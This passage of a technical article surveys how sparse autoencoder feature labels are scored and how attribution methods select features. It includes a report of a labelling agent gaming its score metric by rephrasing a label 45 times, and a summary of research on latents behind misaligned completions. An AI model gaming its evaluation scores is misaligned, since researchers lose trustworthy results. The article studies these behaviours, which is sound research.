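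Paulo and colleagues replaced the activation values with yes-or-no questions. A sparse autoencoder latent is at zero on almost every token, so most of the difficulty lies in telling when it is active at all. In detection, a language model reads the label and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage carry marks, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. A common way to score both is balanced accuracy:

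$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of other passages rejected}\right)$$

A model that always answers yes scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a feature is active on the word "on" only in phrases like "based on", but its label is just "the word 'on'". The label does well on fuzzing, because the marks in the activating passages are on the right word and the marks in the other passages are mostly on different words. It does worse on detection, because many passages contain "on" without activating the feature. Conversely, a label that gives the right subject but the wrong token can pass detection and do badly on fuzzing.

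Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. Embedding scoring, which compares a vector for the label with vectors for the passages, costs about $50. Surprisal scoring measures how much the label raises the probability that a language model assigns to the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

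All of these scores depend on the test passages. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about one token in 10,000. A random sample of text would probably contain neither. A label that mentions only Socrates would then seem perfect, since the right answer would always be "not active". A test therefore has to deliberately include passages that contain each of the feature's triggers.

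### Predicting the effect on the output

Output-based scoring requires intervening on the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold the feature at a high value while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then repeat this with two other features chosen at random. A language model then picks which of the three sets of texts fits the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, labels from activating text passed 49% of the time and VocabProj labels passed 57% of the time.

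Paulo and colleagues measure how much more probable the label *z* becomes to a language model after it reads text generated under the intervention:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the intervention})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\right]$$

Features are compared only at equal strengths of intervention, because a strong enough intervention makes the model repeat itself, which makes any feature easy to describe. Across features, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. Features that are hard to label from their inputs therefore tend to have effects that are somewhat easier to describe, and discarding every label with a low fuzzing score will lose some of these features.

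### Four measures in one test

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score each label in four ways, so that a low score also indicates what is wrong.

| Measure | Procedure | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts to fit the label, and the program compares their activations with those of random passages | The label is too imprecise to produce activating text, or is wrong |
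| Responsiveness | A language model rates whether natural passages contain the concept, and the program compares activations with and without it | The concept often appears without strongly activating the feature |
| Purity | The program checks how many of the most activating passages contain the concept | The feature also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | The program changes the feature's activation and counts how many continuations contain the concept | The feature does not make the model produce the concept |

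Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If *P* is the share of pairs in which the passage with the concept activates the feature more than the passage without it, the score is |2*P* − 1|. The score is 1 when this happens in every pair and 0 when it happens in half of them. Purity is average precision. The program ranks the passages from strongest to weakest activation. For each passage that contains the concept, it calculates the share of passages up to and including that one that contain it, then averages these shares.

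One feature that Puri and colleagues examined responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was only "belt". The label scored low on clarity because a language model given only the word "belt" will write about clothing. It scored high on responsiveness and purity because it is close enough for a reader to recognise the right passages. Another feature responds to "each" and to many unrelated words, which lowers clarity and purity. A test that used only one of these measures could miss either problem.

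The word "faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Jacovi and Goldberg. It refers to one feature's power to bring a concept into the output:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is at zero, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest share at any of the strengths tried.

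Two scores for the same label can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the feature that activates on business competition but promotes war is labelled "competition in business and finance". In the detection test, a reader accepts nine of ten activating passages and rejects nine of ten others, so the score is 0.9. In the output test, 2% of continuations are about business competition when the feature is set to zero. At the best amplification, this rises only to 4%, because most of the new text is about war. Faithfulness is therefore (0.04 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.02. If the label were "war" and amplification raised the share of continuations about war from 2% to 60%, faithfulness would be 0.59, but a reader who looked for war in the activating passages would do little better than guess.

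Real labels show a similar gap. For latents in Gemma 2 2B, the labels that Puri and colleagues wrote from activating text averaged 0.57 for clarity, 0.78 for responsiveness and 0.69 for purity, but only 0.21 for faithfulness. Labels based on the tokens that a feature promotes scored 0.29 for faithfulness but did worse than the first set on the other three measures. For ordinary neurons in the same model, faithfulness was about 0.01. The labels may not be the only cause of the low faithfulness scores, since changing a single feature often does little to the output and the measure doesn't count a feature's suppression of a concept.

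### Keeping the best of several labels

A program can write several labels for each feature, score them, and keep the best, as Choi and colleagues did with simulation scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels selected this way with single labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In their input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passes if the first five have the higher average activation. The selected labels passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the single labels.

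Selecting labels by a score improves what that score measures but may worsen other qualities. Puri and colleagues took the top 10% of Choi's labels by simulation score and found that they were barely better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

The winning score is also too high on average, because a label is more likely to win when random error raises its score. If five equally good labels each receive a score with a random error of 0.05 (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 0.06 above the true value on average. A program can correct this by scoring the winner again on new passages.

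### An audit of 50 labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked labels by hand. They took the first 50 latents from a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label them with Delphi, the program that Paulo and colleagues built. They required a label to cover most of the feature's activations, stay within one or two short sentences, hold up on edge cases, have a clear scope and mention any clear effect on the output. Of the 50 labels, 19 failed:

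- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the inputs of a feature that is better explained by its effect on the next token.
- Two were wrong. One described "short substrings", but the feature responds to tokens that end in "u".
- Three were correct but unclear or wordy. One used 89 words to list days of the week and time expressions where 14 would have been enough.

The 38% failure rate is rough, because only one team judged the labels and even a random sample of 50 would be compatible with a true rate between about a quarter and a half. The types of failure are more informative than the total. The seven labels that missed an effect on the output could all have passed detection and fuzzing, since neither test measures effects on the output.

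Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, a language model with tools, to fix these problems. It can write sentences to test a hypothesis, look at weak activations, steer the model, score its own label and revise it. It costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times more than Delphi's usual labels. They also asked human interpretability researchers to write labels with the full set of tools on Neuronpedia. All three methods labelled 27 features:

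| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

These results may mean that many features have no clean, short description, in which case no method can score much higher. Parkhamchuk and Payne found some support for this when they sorted features by how much of their activation falls on a single token. The best label from any method scored an average of 91.6% for the most concentrated features and 76.7% for the most diffuse. They also found that weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier than the top examples suggest.

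The other reading is that the scoring method penalises careful labels. One feature is active on "so far", and Delphi's label, which named just that phrase, scored 97.5% on detection. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. The human label applies to every passage that Delphi's does, so it should have lost points only on passages with the extra phrases. The drop of nearly 40 points suggests that the scoring model couldn't apply it properly. For another feature, the human label described what the feature does, anticipating a word related to applications, and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%.

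The scoring method probably explains most of the gap between the human experts and the programs. Even on the most concentrated features, where a short description clearly exists, human labels averaged only 70.0%, while the agent's reached 91.6%. Human labels did almost as well as the others on the embedding test, in which no model has to apply the label as a rule. Paulo and colleagues had also found that human-written labels scored about the same as those from Llama and Claude, so labels do not score badly just because people wrote them. The features themselves may still explain why even the best labels do worse on diffuse features. Both conclusions are tentative because each of the two extreme groups had only five features.

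The agent was optimising these scores, and it rarely used its steering tool because knowing a feature's effect on the output did not raise them. For one feature, it rephrased its label 45 times trying to gain 2%, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that all their approaches drifted towards gaming the score.

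### Separating bad labels from bad features

A low score can mean that the label or the feature is bad. Two methods avoid this ambiguity by testing the feature without a label.

A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on text similar to text known to activate it. To estimate this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating passages for each feature, asked for ten new ones like them, and measured the share of the new passages that activated the feature. They studied an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

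The generated passages could have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with real ones without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its activating text, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures therefore come mostly from the features. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays at zero when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active.

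Only about 6% of the well-scoring features had this problem, but Tian and colleagues had first removed rare features and features that did not activate on shortened passages. This filtering excluded 79% of features in autoencoders of this size, so the share among all features could be quite different. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew larger. Low sensitivity makes it risky to draw conclusions from a feature's absence when explaining an output. If a feature labelled "Texas" is at zero, the model may still be representing Texas through another feature.

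Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, propose that a feature is interpretable if people who have seen examples can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if nobody can put the pattern into words. Their test, intruder detection, asks a reader to pick out the one passage in five that does not activate the feature, so guessing is right 20% of the time. On 105 features from a small language model, people were right 64% of the time on average, and 78% when the activating passages came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

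Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human ones. It generally found the latents less interpretable than people did, so it wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice. The human readers were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who know this kind of data well, so other people might do worse.

These results count against the idea that most features are meaningless. Most of the latents had a pattern that people could recognise, and accuracy stayed above chance even on weak activations. But a recognisable pattern may not fit into a short sentence, so some features could pass this test and never receive a good label.

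### High scores in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores show that researchers have found something the network learned. They took Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random ones. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both versions, labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

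The scores for random and trained networks were similar in the larger models but differed more in the smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in single-layer models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that the network received no consistent information about the text. The control scores were close to chance, so the test could detect meaningless features.

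The likely explanation is that even random layers preserve some information about which token the network received. A latent can then respond to one word, and a label that names that word will be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In random networks the latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. They argue that the average score cannot reveal this difference, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks.

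Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made the autoencoder partly random. They froze its feature directions or its activation patterns at random starting values, or let the directions move only slightly from those values, and trained the rest. These versions averaged 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Intervention scores may discriminate better, since Paulo and colleagues found that these scores clearly separated the latents of a trained autoencoder from those of a random one.

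A label that scores highly in a random network still correctly describes when its latent is active, but the latent is not part of any computation the network learned.

### How much of the score comes from the label?

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can beat language models at fuzzing without using the label. Chen analysed the results of 1,001 past fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2. The program that builds these tests marks only the more strongly active tokens in activating passages. For the other passages, it sets the number of marks by counting all active tokens, including weak ones. The other passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. A rule based only on the number of marks has a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

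The language models do not seem to have exploited this flaw. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule scored no better than chance, while Llama 3.1 70B scored almost the same as before. Chen also did not show that any published ranking of autoencoders is wrong. Still, a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret when a rule that ignores the label can reach 0.97.

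A simple check is to score the feature again with another feature's label. On newly built passages, Llama 3.1 8B had an average simulation score of 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones. Jev, a commercial decision model, scored 0.331 and 0.013. The scores with the right labels are modest, but nearly all of each one depends on the label being right.

Scores for individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of activating passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. When only the random draw changed, the ten features with the best simulation, detection or purity scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. Averages over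 many features were much more stable.

Detection was the most reliable of the four methods they tested. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the label was only paraphrased, yet its scores agreed best with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues. Scores can agree with human judgement across a set of labels but be too noisy to show whether a single label is good. For one feature, it is safer to average the scores from several draws and to use more than one method.

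Zhang and Wang are also concerned that averages count every feature equally. A few features account for a large share of an autoencoder's total activation, and an explanation is likely to include them. Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 autoencoders by giving a language model a label and three passages, and asking it to order the passages by how strongly they activate the feature. The order was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest share of activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

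The difference persisted when the models and the length of the labels changed, so it is probably real, but it is small, and it was not significant in two of the seven autoencoder designs. Guessing would be right only one time in six, so the dominant features are still far from meaningless. Zhang and Wang describe the dominant features as those that contribute most to the model's computation, but they measured share of activation, and a strongly active feature can have little effect on the output.

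### What a good score supports

A good detection score supports a claim about when a feature is active. If the label "Texas" scores well on varied passages, and a wrong label scores badly on the same ones, it is reasonable to expect the feature to be active on text about Texas. It is then also reasonable to read the feature's activation on the Dallas prompt as a sign that the model is representing Texas. The score is not evidence that the feature helped to produce "Austin", because the test does not measure the feature's effect on the output.

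A good output score doesn't fill this gap, because it shows only what the feature can do when researchers force it on. On the Dallas prompt, the model itself sets the feature's activation, and many other features may add to its effect or cancel it. Researchers therefore have to measure the feature's contribution to "Austin" on that prompt.

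## Which features are chosen to explain a particular output?

A cross-layer transcoder has about a hundred active features at each token position, so even a prompt as short as the Dallas one involves roughly a thousand. An explanation can include a few dozen at most. A feature's effect on the output depends on what later layers do with it as well as on its activation, so choosing the most active features is unreliable. For example, a feature for plain factual statements might be very active on the Dallas prompt but barely affect the choice between "Austin" and "Sacramento". Activations also aren't on a common scale, because a feature with a short decoder vector can have a high activation and still add little to the residual stream.

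Image classifiers have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". An earlier method translated the classifier's whole internal vector into words and produced "cushions", which are prominent in the picture. Yamauchi and colleagues first selected the six features that contributed most to the "cat" logit, and their explanation was "whisker spots".

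### Activation times gradient

The direct way to find out whether a feature mattered is to change it and run the model again. In activation patching, researchers give the feature the value it has on a different prompt and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every feature, which is too expensive for a dictionary of millions. Most methods therefore estimate the effect with an attribution score. The simplest one is

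$$\text{score}(f) = (a_f - a_f^{0})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_f}$$

Here *a<sub>f</sub>* is the feature's activation, *a<sub>f</sub>*<sup>0</sup> is a baseline value (often zero), and *m* is the target, meaning the quantity to explain. The last term is the gradient, which measures how much the target changes per unit of activation. One backward pass gives the gradients for all features.

The following numbers are invented. The target is the logit for "Austin", and the baseline is zero.

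| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 12.0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Dallas | 9.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Texas | 6.0 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Oil industry | 5.0 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Say a capital | 4.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

"Factual statements" and "Dallas" have the highest activations, but "Texas" and "Say a capital" have the highest scores, even though "Say a capital" has the lowest activation of all. The oil feature lowers the logit for "Austin", perhaps because it makes "Houston" more likely. A program that keeps only positive scores would leave this feature out, so a reader would not learn that part of the network made the answer less likely.

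The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline comes from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the "Say a capital" feature is probably about as active on both prompts, so it scores close to zero. With this baseline, the features that score high are mostly those whose activity differs between the two prompts.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a feature's activation, so it can misstate the effect of removing the feature entirely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a logit rises by 1.5 for each unit of a feature's activation up to 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 6, the gradient and the score are both zero, but setting the feature to zero would lower the logit by 3.

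Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the way from the baseline to the actual value:

$$\text{IG}(f) = (a_f - a_f^{0}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_f}\bigg|_{\mathbf{a}^0 + \alpha(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{a}^0)} d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1.5 for the first third of the path and zero for the rest. The average is 0.5, so the score is 6 × 0.5 = 3, which is correct. In practice, a program samples a limited number of points, each of which needs its own backward pass. With ten evenly spaced points, three fall on the slope, and the score is 2.7.

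Yamauchi and colleagues selected their six features in this way, using 100 points. To check the selection, they synthesised images that strongly activate the chosen features and ran the classifier on those images. When the features were neurons of a vision transformer (an image classifier with attention layers), the classifier assigned only 11% of the images to the original class, compared with 99% when they were sparse autoencoder latents. For the older ResNet-50 design, neurons did better than latents, with 92% against 83%. A sound scoring rule can therefore still give a poor selection if the features are unsuitable.

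### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Its basic rule for a linear layer is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance of unit *j*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of input *i*, and *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight between them. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, which prevents the procedure from creating or losing relevance on the way down.

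Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted this to activation patching in language models. Their score replaces the gradient with the coefficient *ρ* that LRP assigns to the feature:

$$\text{RelP}(f) = (a_f - a_f^{0})\,\rho_f$$

A program can obtain the coefficient by computing ordinary gradients after turning the network's nonlinear steps into fixed multipliers. For each prompt it uses the values that these steps actually had:

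| Operation | Formula | Part held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling (RMSNorm) | *x<sub>i</sub>* / √(ε + mean of *x*²) | The denominator |
| MLP nonlinearity (SiLU) | *x<sub>i</sub>* σ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) | σ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) |
| Attention | Σ *A<sub>qk</sub>* *v<sub>k</sub>* | The attention weights *A<sub>qk</sub>* |

Many MLPs also multiply two signals together, and multiplying each signal by its ordinary gradient then counts the result twice. If the signals are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but each signal gets 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient, so each signal gets 3.

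Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient scores and RelP scores with the effects measured by activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about one person giving an object to another. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 for the gradient scores and 0.956 for the RelP scores. However, the test scored whole MLP outputs, and an explanation needs scores for individual features.

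Arora and colleagues used RelP to find the roughly 200 neurons that reproduce a model's choice of verb form. RelP needed one backward pass and selected neurons better than integrated gradients, which used ten. It was also slightly better with autoencoders for MLP outputs, but not with those for the residual stream. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the two methods about equally good on autoencoder features in a much smaller model. RelP's main advantage for autoencoder latents therefore seems to be that it needs less computation, while for neurons it also seems more accurate.

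### Building an attribution graph

These scores connect each feature to the output. An explanation that includes a step between features, such as Dallas features activating Texas features, also needs scores for the connections between features. Ameisen and colleagues compute these with a replacement model made for one prompt.

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the denominators of its rescaling steps and the output of each MLP. They then replace the MLPs with transcoder features. The transcoders' output never exactly matches that of the MLPs, so the researchers add the difference back as a fixed error term. The larger this term is, the more the graph leaves out. With the attention patterns and denominators also fixed at their recorded values, the replacement model gives exactly the same logits as the original on this prompt, but this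 doesn't guarantee that the two models work in the same way.

After these steps, the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold. The effect of one feature on a later one is therefore a product like the one in WeightLens, extended to paths through attention:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \mathbf{d}_s^{\top} J\, \mathbf{e}_t$$

Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of the earlier feature *s*, **d**<sub>s</sub> is its decoder vector, and **e**<sub>t</sub> is the encoder vector of the later feature *t*. The matrix *J* describes how information travels between them through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. For a cross-layer transcoder, the weight is a sum of such terms, one for each layer that *s* writes to before *t*. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, active features, error terms and output logits, and its edges have these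 weights. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to the total input it receives before its threshold is applied.

The next step is to score each node by its influence on the output, including influence through other features. The program takes the absolute value of every edge and divides it by the total for the node it leads to, so that the shares into each node sum to 1. If *N* is the matrix of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

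$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

In an invented example, "Austin" receives 50% of its input from Texas, 30% from "Say a capital" and 20% from Dallas, and Texas receives 80% of its own input from Dallas. Dallas has an influence of 0.2 directly and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through Texas, for a total of 0.6. This is more than the 0.5 for Texas, although Texas has the larger direct edge. When a graph includes several possible next tokens, the program weights the influence on each by its probability.

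Influence has no sign because the calculation uses absolute values. A feature that raises "Austin" along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another has a large influence, but its activation times gradient could be zero. Influence is a good reason to include a feature in a graph, but a reader has to look at the signs of the edges to know whether the feature helped or hindered the answer.

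Ameisen and colleagues checked these scores on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, the direct edge to the logit came second, and activation came last.

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph includes the information that attention moves between positions but not why attention moves it. Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their model completes with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly directs attention, in which case the feature scores would miss its role however carefully one computed them.

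### How the threshold sets the length of the story

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose both thresholds by hand to make the graphs manageable, so the cutoffs don't reflect a boundary in the network between relevant and irrelevant features.

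Patel and colleagues used two thresholds with Gemma 2 2B. At 0.4, which keeps the nodes responsible for 40% of the influence, a graph about capitals had roughly 40 to 80 features, and the Dallas graph had 42. At 0.7, a more varied set of graphs averaged about 585. The prompts differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole increase. Still, from these numbers one would expect many of the features to have little influence each. Having a language model label and group the features cost about 5 cents per graph at the lower threshold and 60 cents at the higher one.

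A lower threshold gives a shorter explanation but can remove an essential step. In one of the 100 capital questions that Patel and colleagues tested at a threshold of 0.4, the pruned graph had no feature for the intermediate state or country. A reader could conclude that the model went straight to the answer, when the features for the intermediate step might only have fallen below the threshold. At the higher threshold, most of the extra features joined existing groups, so the final explanation grew much less than the graph.

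Other methods prune differently. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores each feature by its attribution to the correct logit in one backward pass, which avoids inverting a large matrix. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a program that traces and labels neurons, keeps every neuron whose score exceeds 0.5% of the target. With a minimum score, the number kept varies with how widely the computation is spread, whereas Yamauchi and colleagues always take the top six features, even if those six account for very little of the output. Researchers can try different settings with the library described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which builds graphs for open models.

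### Choosing the target

So far the target has been the logit for "Austin". But a model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a feature that raises every logit by the same amount can have a large score for "Austin" without making that answer any more likely.

The next table extends the invented example to the logits for "Sacramento" and "Houston". Each of the first three columns gives every feature's activation times gradient for one logit, and the other columns combine these values.

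| Feature | Austin | Sacramento | Houston | Sum of all three | Austin − Sacramento | Austin − Houston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Dallas | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Texas | 2.40 | −0.60 | 2.10 | 3.90 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Oil industry | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Say a capital | 2.00 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

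The features that best explain the output "Austin" depend on which alternative it is compared with. For "Why Austin and not Sacramento?", the Texas feature matters most and "Say a capital" contributes almost nothing, because both cities are state capitals. "Say a capital" ranks above Texas when the question is "Why Austin and not Houston?", because both cities are in Texas. Each explanation is correct, but they answer different questions, so a written explanation should state which one it answers.

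*ADAG* uses the sum of the five highest logits as its target. This helps find what the likely answers have in common, such as being capitals. It is less suitable for explaining why one of them had the highest logit, because a feature that raises one answer's logit and lowers another's can have little effect on the sum.

A difference between two logits works well when there is one natural alternative to the output. In their study of verb forms, Arora and colleagues subtracted the logit for "is" from the logit for "are" for a sentence that starts with "The parents". The subtraction removes features that merely promote a verb, which helps to explain how so few neurons could account for the result. Those neurons would not be enough to explain why the model produced a verb at all.

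### Comparing completions that show a behaviour with ones that don't

A contrastive target can also cover a whole response. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI looked for latents behind misaligned completions, which are responses that go against the developer's intentions. One of their models, trained on inaccurate health information, also behaved badly on other subjects. They sampled aligned and misaligned responses to the same prompts until they had 35 pairs.

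For each latent *i* at prompt token *t*, they estimated how much removing the latent's direction would reduce the probability of a response:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t - \bar{\mathbf{a}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **d**<sub>i</sub> is the latent's decoder direction, **a**<sub>t</sub> is the activation vector, and **ā** is its average over many prompts. The vector **g**<sub>t</sub> is the gradient of the loss, which is high when the model assigns the response a low probability. The formula is activation times gradient, with **ā** as the baseline. They then subtracted the score for the aligned response from the score for the misaligned one and averaged the difference over tokens and pairs. Features that support both responses equally, such as those for the prompt's topic, tend to cancel out.

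Dupre la Tour and Mossing had previously selected latents by how much their activations differed between the misaligned model and an aligned one. To compare this method with attribution, they steered with the top 100 latents from each and had GPT-5 grade the responses. More of the latents selected by attribution changed how much the model misbehaved, and the average change was larger. They got the same result with a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have.

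The same latent ranked first in both cases. Steering an aligned model with it increased misaligned responses by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsements by 40% in the second. GPT-5 described the passages that most activated the latent as political argument and commentary, but the text the steered model produced as provocative and incendiary. A label based only on the activating passages would have made this latent look like an unlikely cause of bad health advice.

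Steering, like the output scores for labels, does not measure how much the latent contributed to any one of the original responses. Because the method averages over many pairs, it explains a tendency better than a single output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also note that their estimate is poor where the gradient changes a lot between the baseline and the actual value, as in the flat logit example.

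### Do attribution scores match measured effects?

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between several scoring methods confirms their selection of features. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, scores each feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added to different combinations of the other features.

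Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 latents for layer 7. They trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from the latents whether a film review is positive or negative. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and activation times gradient separately to score each latent's contribution to the probe's prediction. They then ablated or steered latents in GPT-2 to measure their real effects, recording the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

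For the neural-network probe, the three methods ranked 116 latents similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the effects of steering. Their correlation with the size of the effect was at most 0.28, and their correlation with its direction was slightly negative for all three and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The methods' agreement with each other was therefore poor evidence of which latents push GPT-2 towards a positive word.

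Part of the mismatch may arise because the scores explain a probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. A latent can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The study therefore doesn't show that scores computed from a model's own logits would do as badly, and the results from RelP and from attribution graphs suggest that such scores can do much better. The study also covers only one small model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task, and many of its correlations were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

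Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP scores for an individual sentence with scores averaged over many sentences. When inactive latents were included, the sentence's own scores predicted the size of ablation effects far better, with a correlation of 0.41 for the linear probe, against −0.27 for the averaged scores. But many latents with high average scores were inactive in the sentence, so ablating them did nothing. A score can look accurate simply because it is zero for inactive latents. Among active latents, the advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.20 for the sentence's own scores and 0.29 for the averaged scores. The sentence's own scores were still better at predicting the direction of an effect.

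In the other test, they knew where the sentiment came from because they had edited the sentences. When they added a short clause with a positive or negative word, SHAP told the changed latents apart from random ones fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted such a word, SHAP scored 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. If so, a list of top features will be a poor guide to outputs that depend on something missing from the text.

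### A case where the contributions add up exactly

For a linear model, each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. SHAP, integrated gradients and activation times gradient all give the weight multiplied by the feature's difference from the baseline, and the contributions add up to the output. *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses this to predict whether a clinical trial will be completed or end early.

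Shen used an autoencoder for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had a language model name 11,082 of its latents, of which 1,772 passed a detection test. The probe records only whether each concept appears in a trial's protocol:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

*P* is the probability that the trial ends early, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if concept *j* is present and 0 if not. Each concept therefore multiplies the odds, *P* / (1 − *P*), by a fixed factor. For one study of rectal cancer, the intercept *b* was zero and the factors were:

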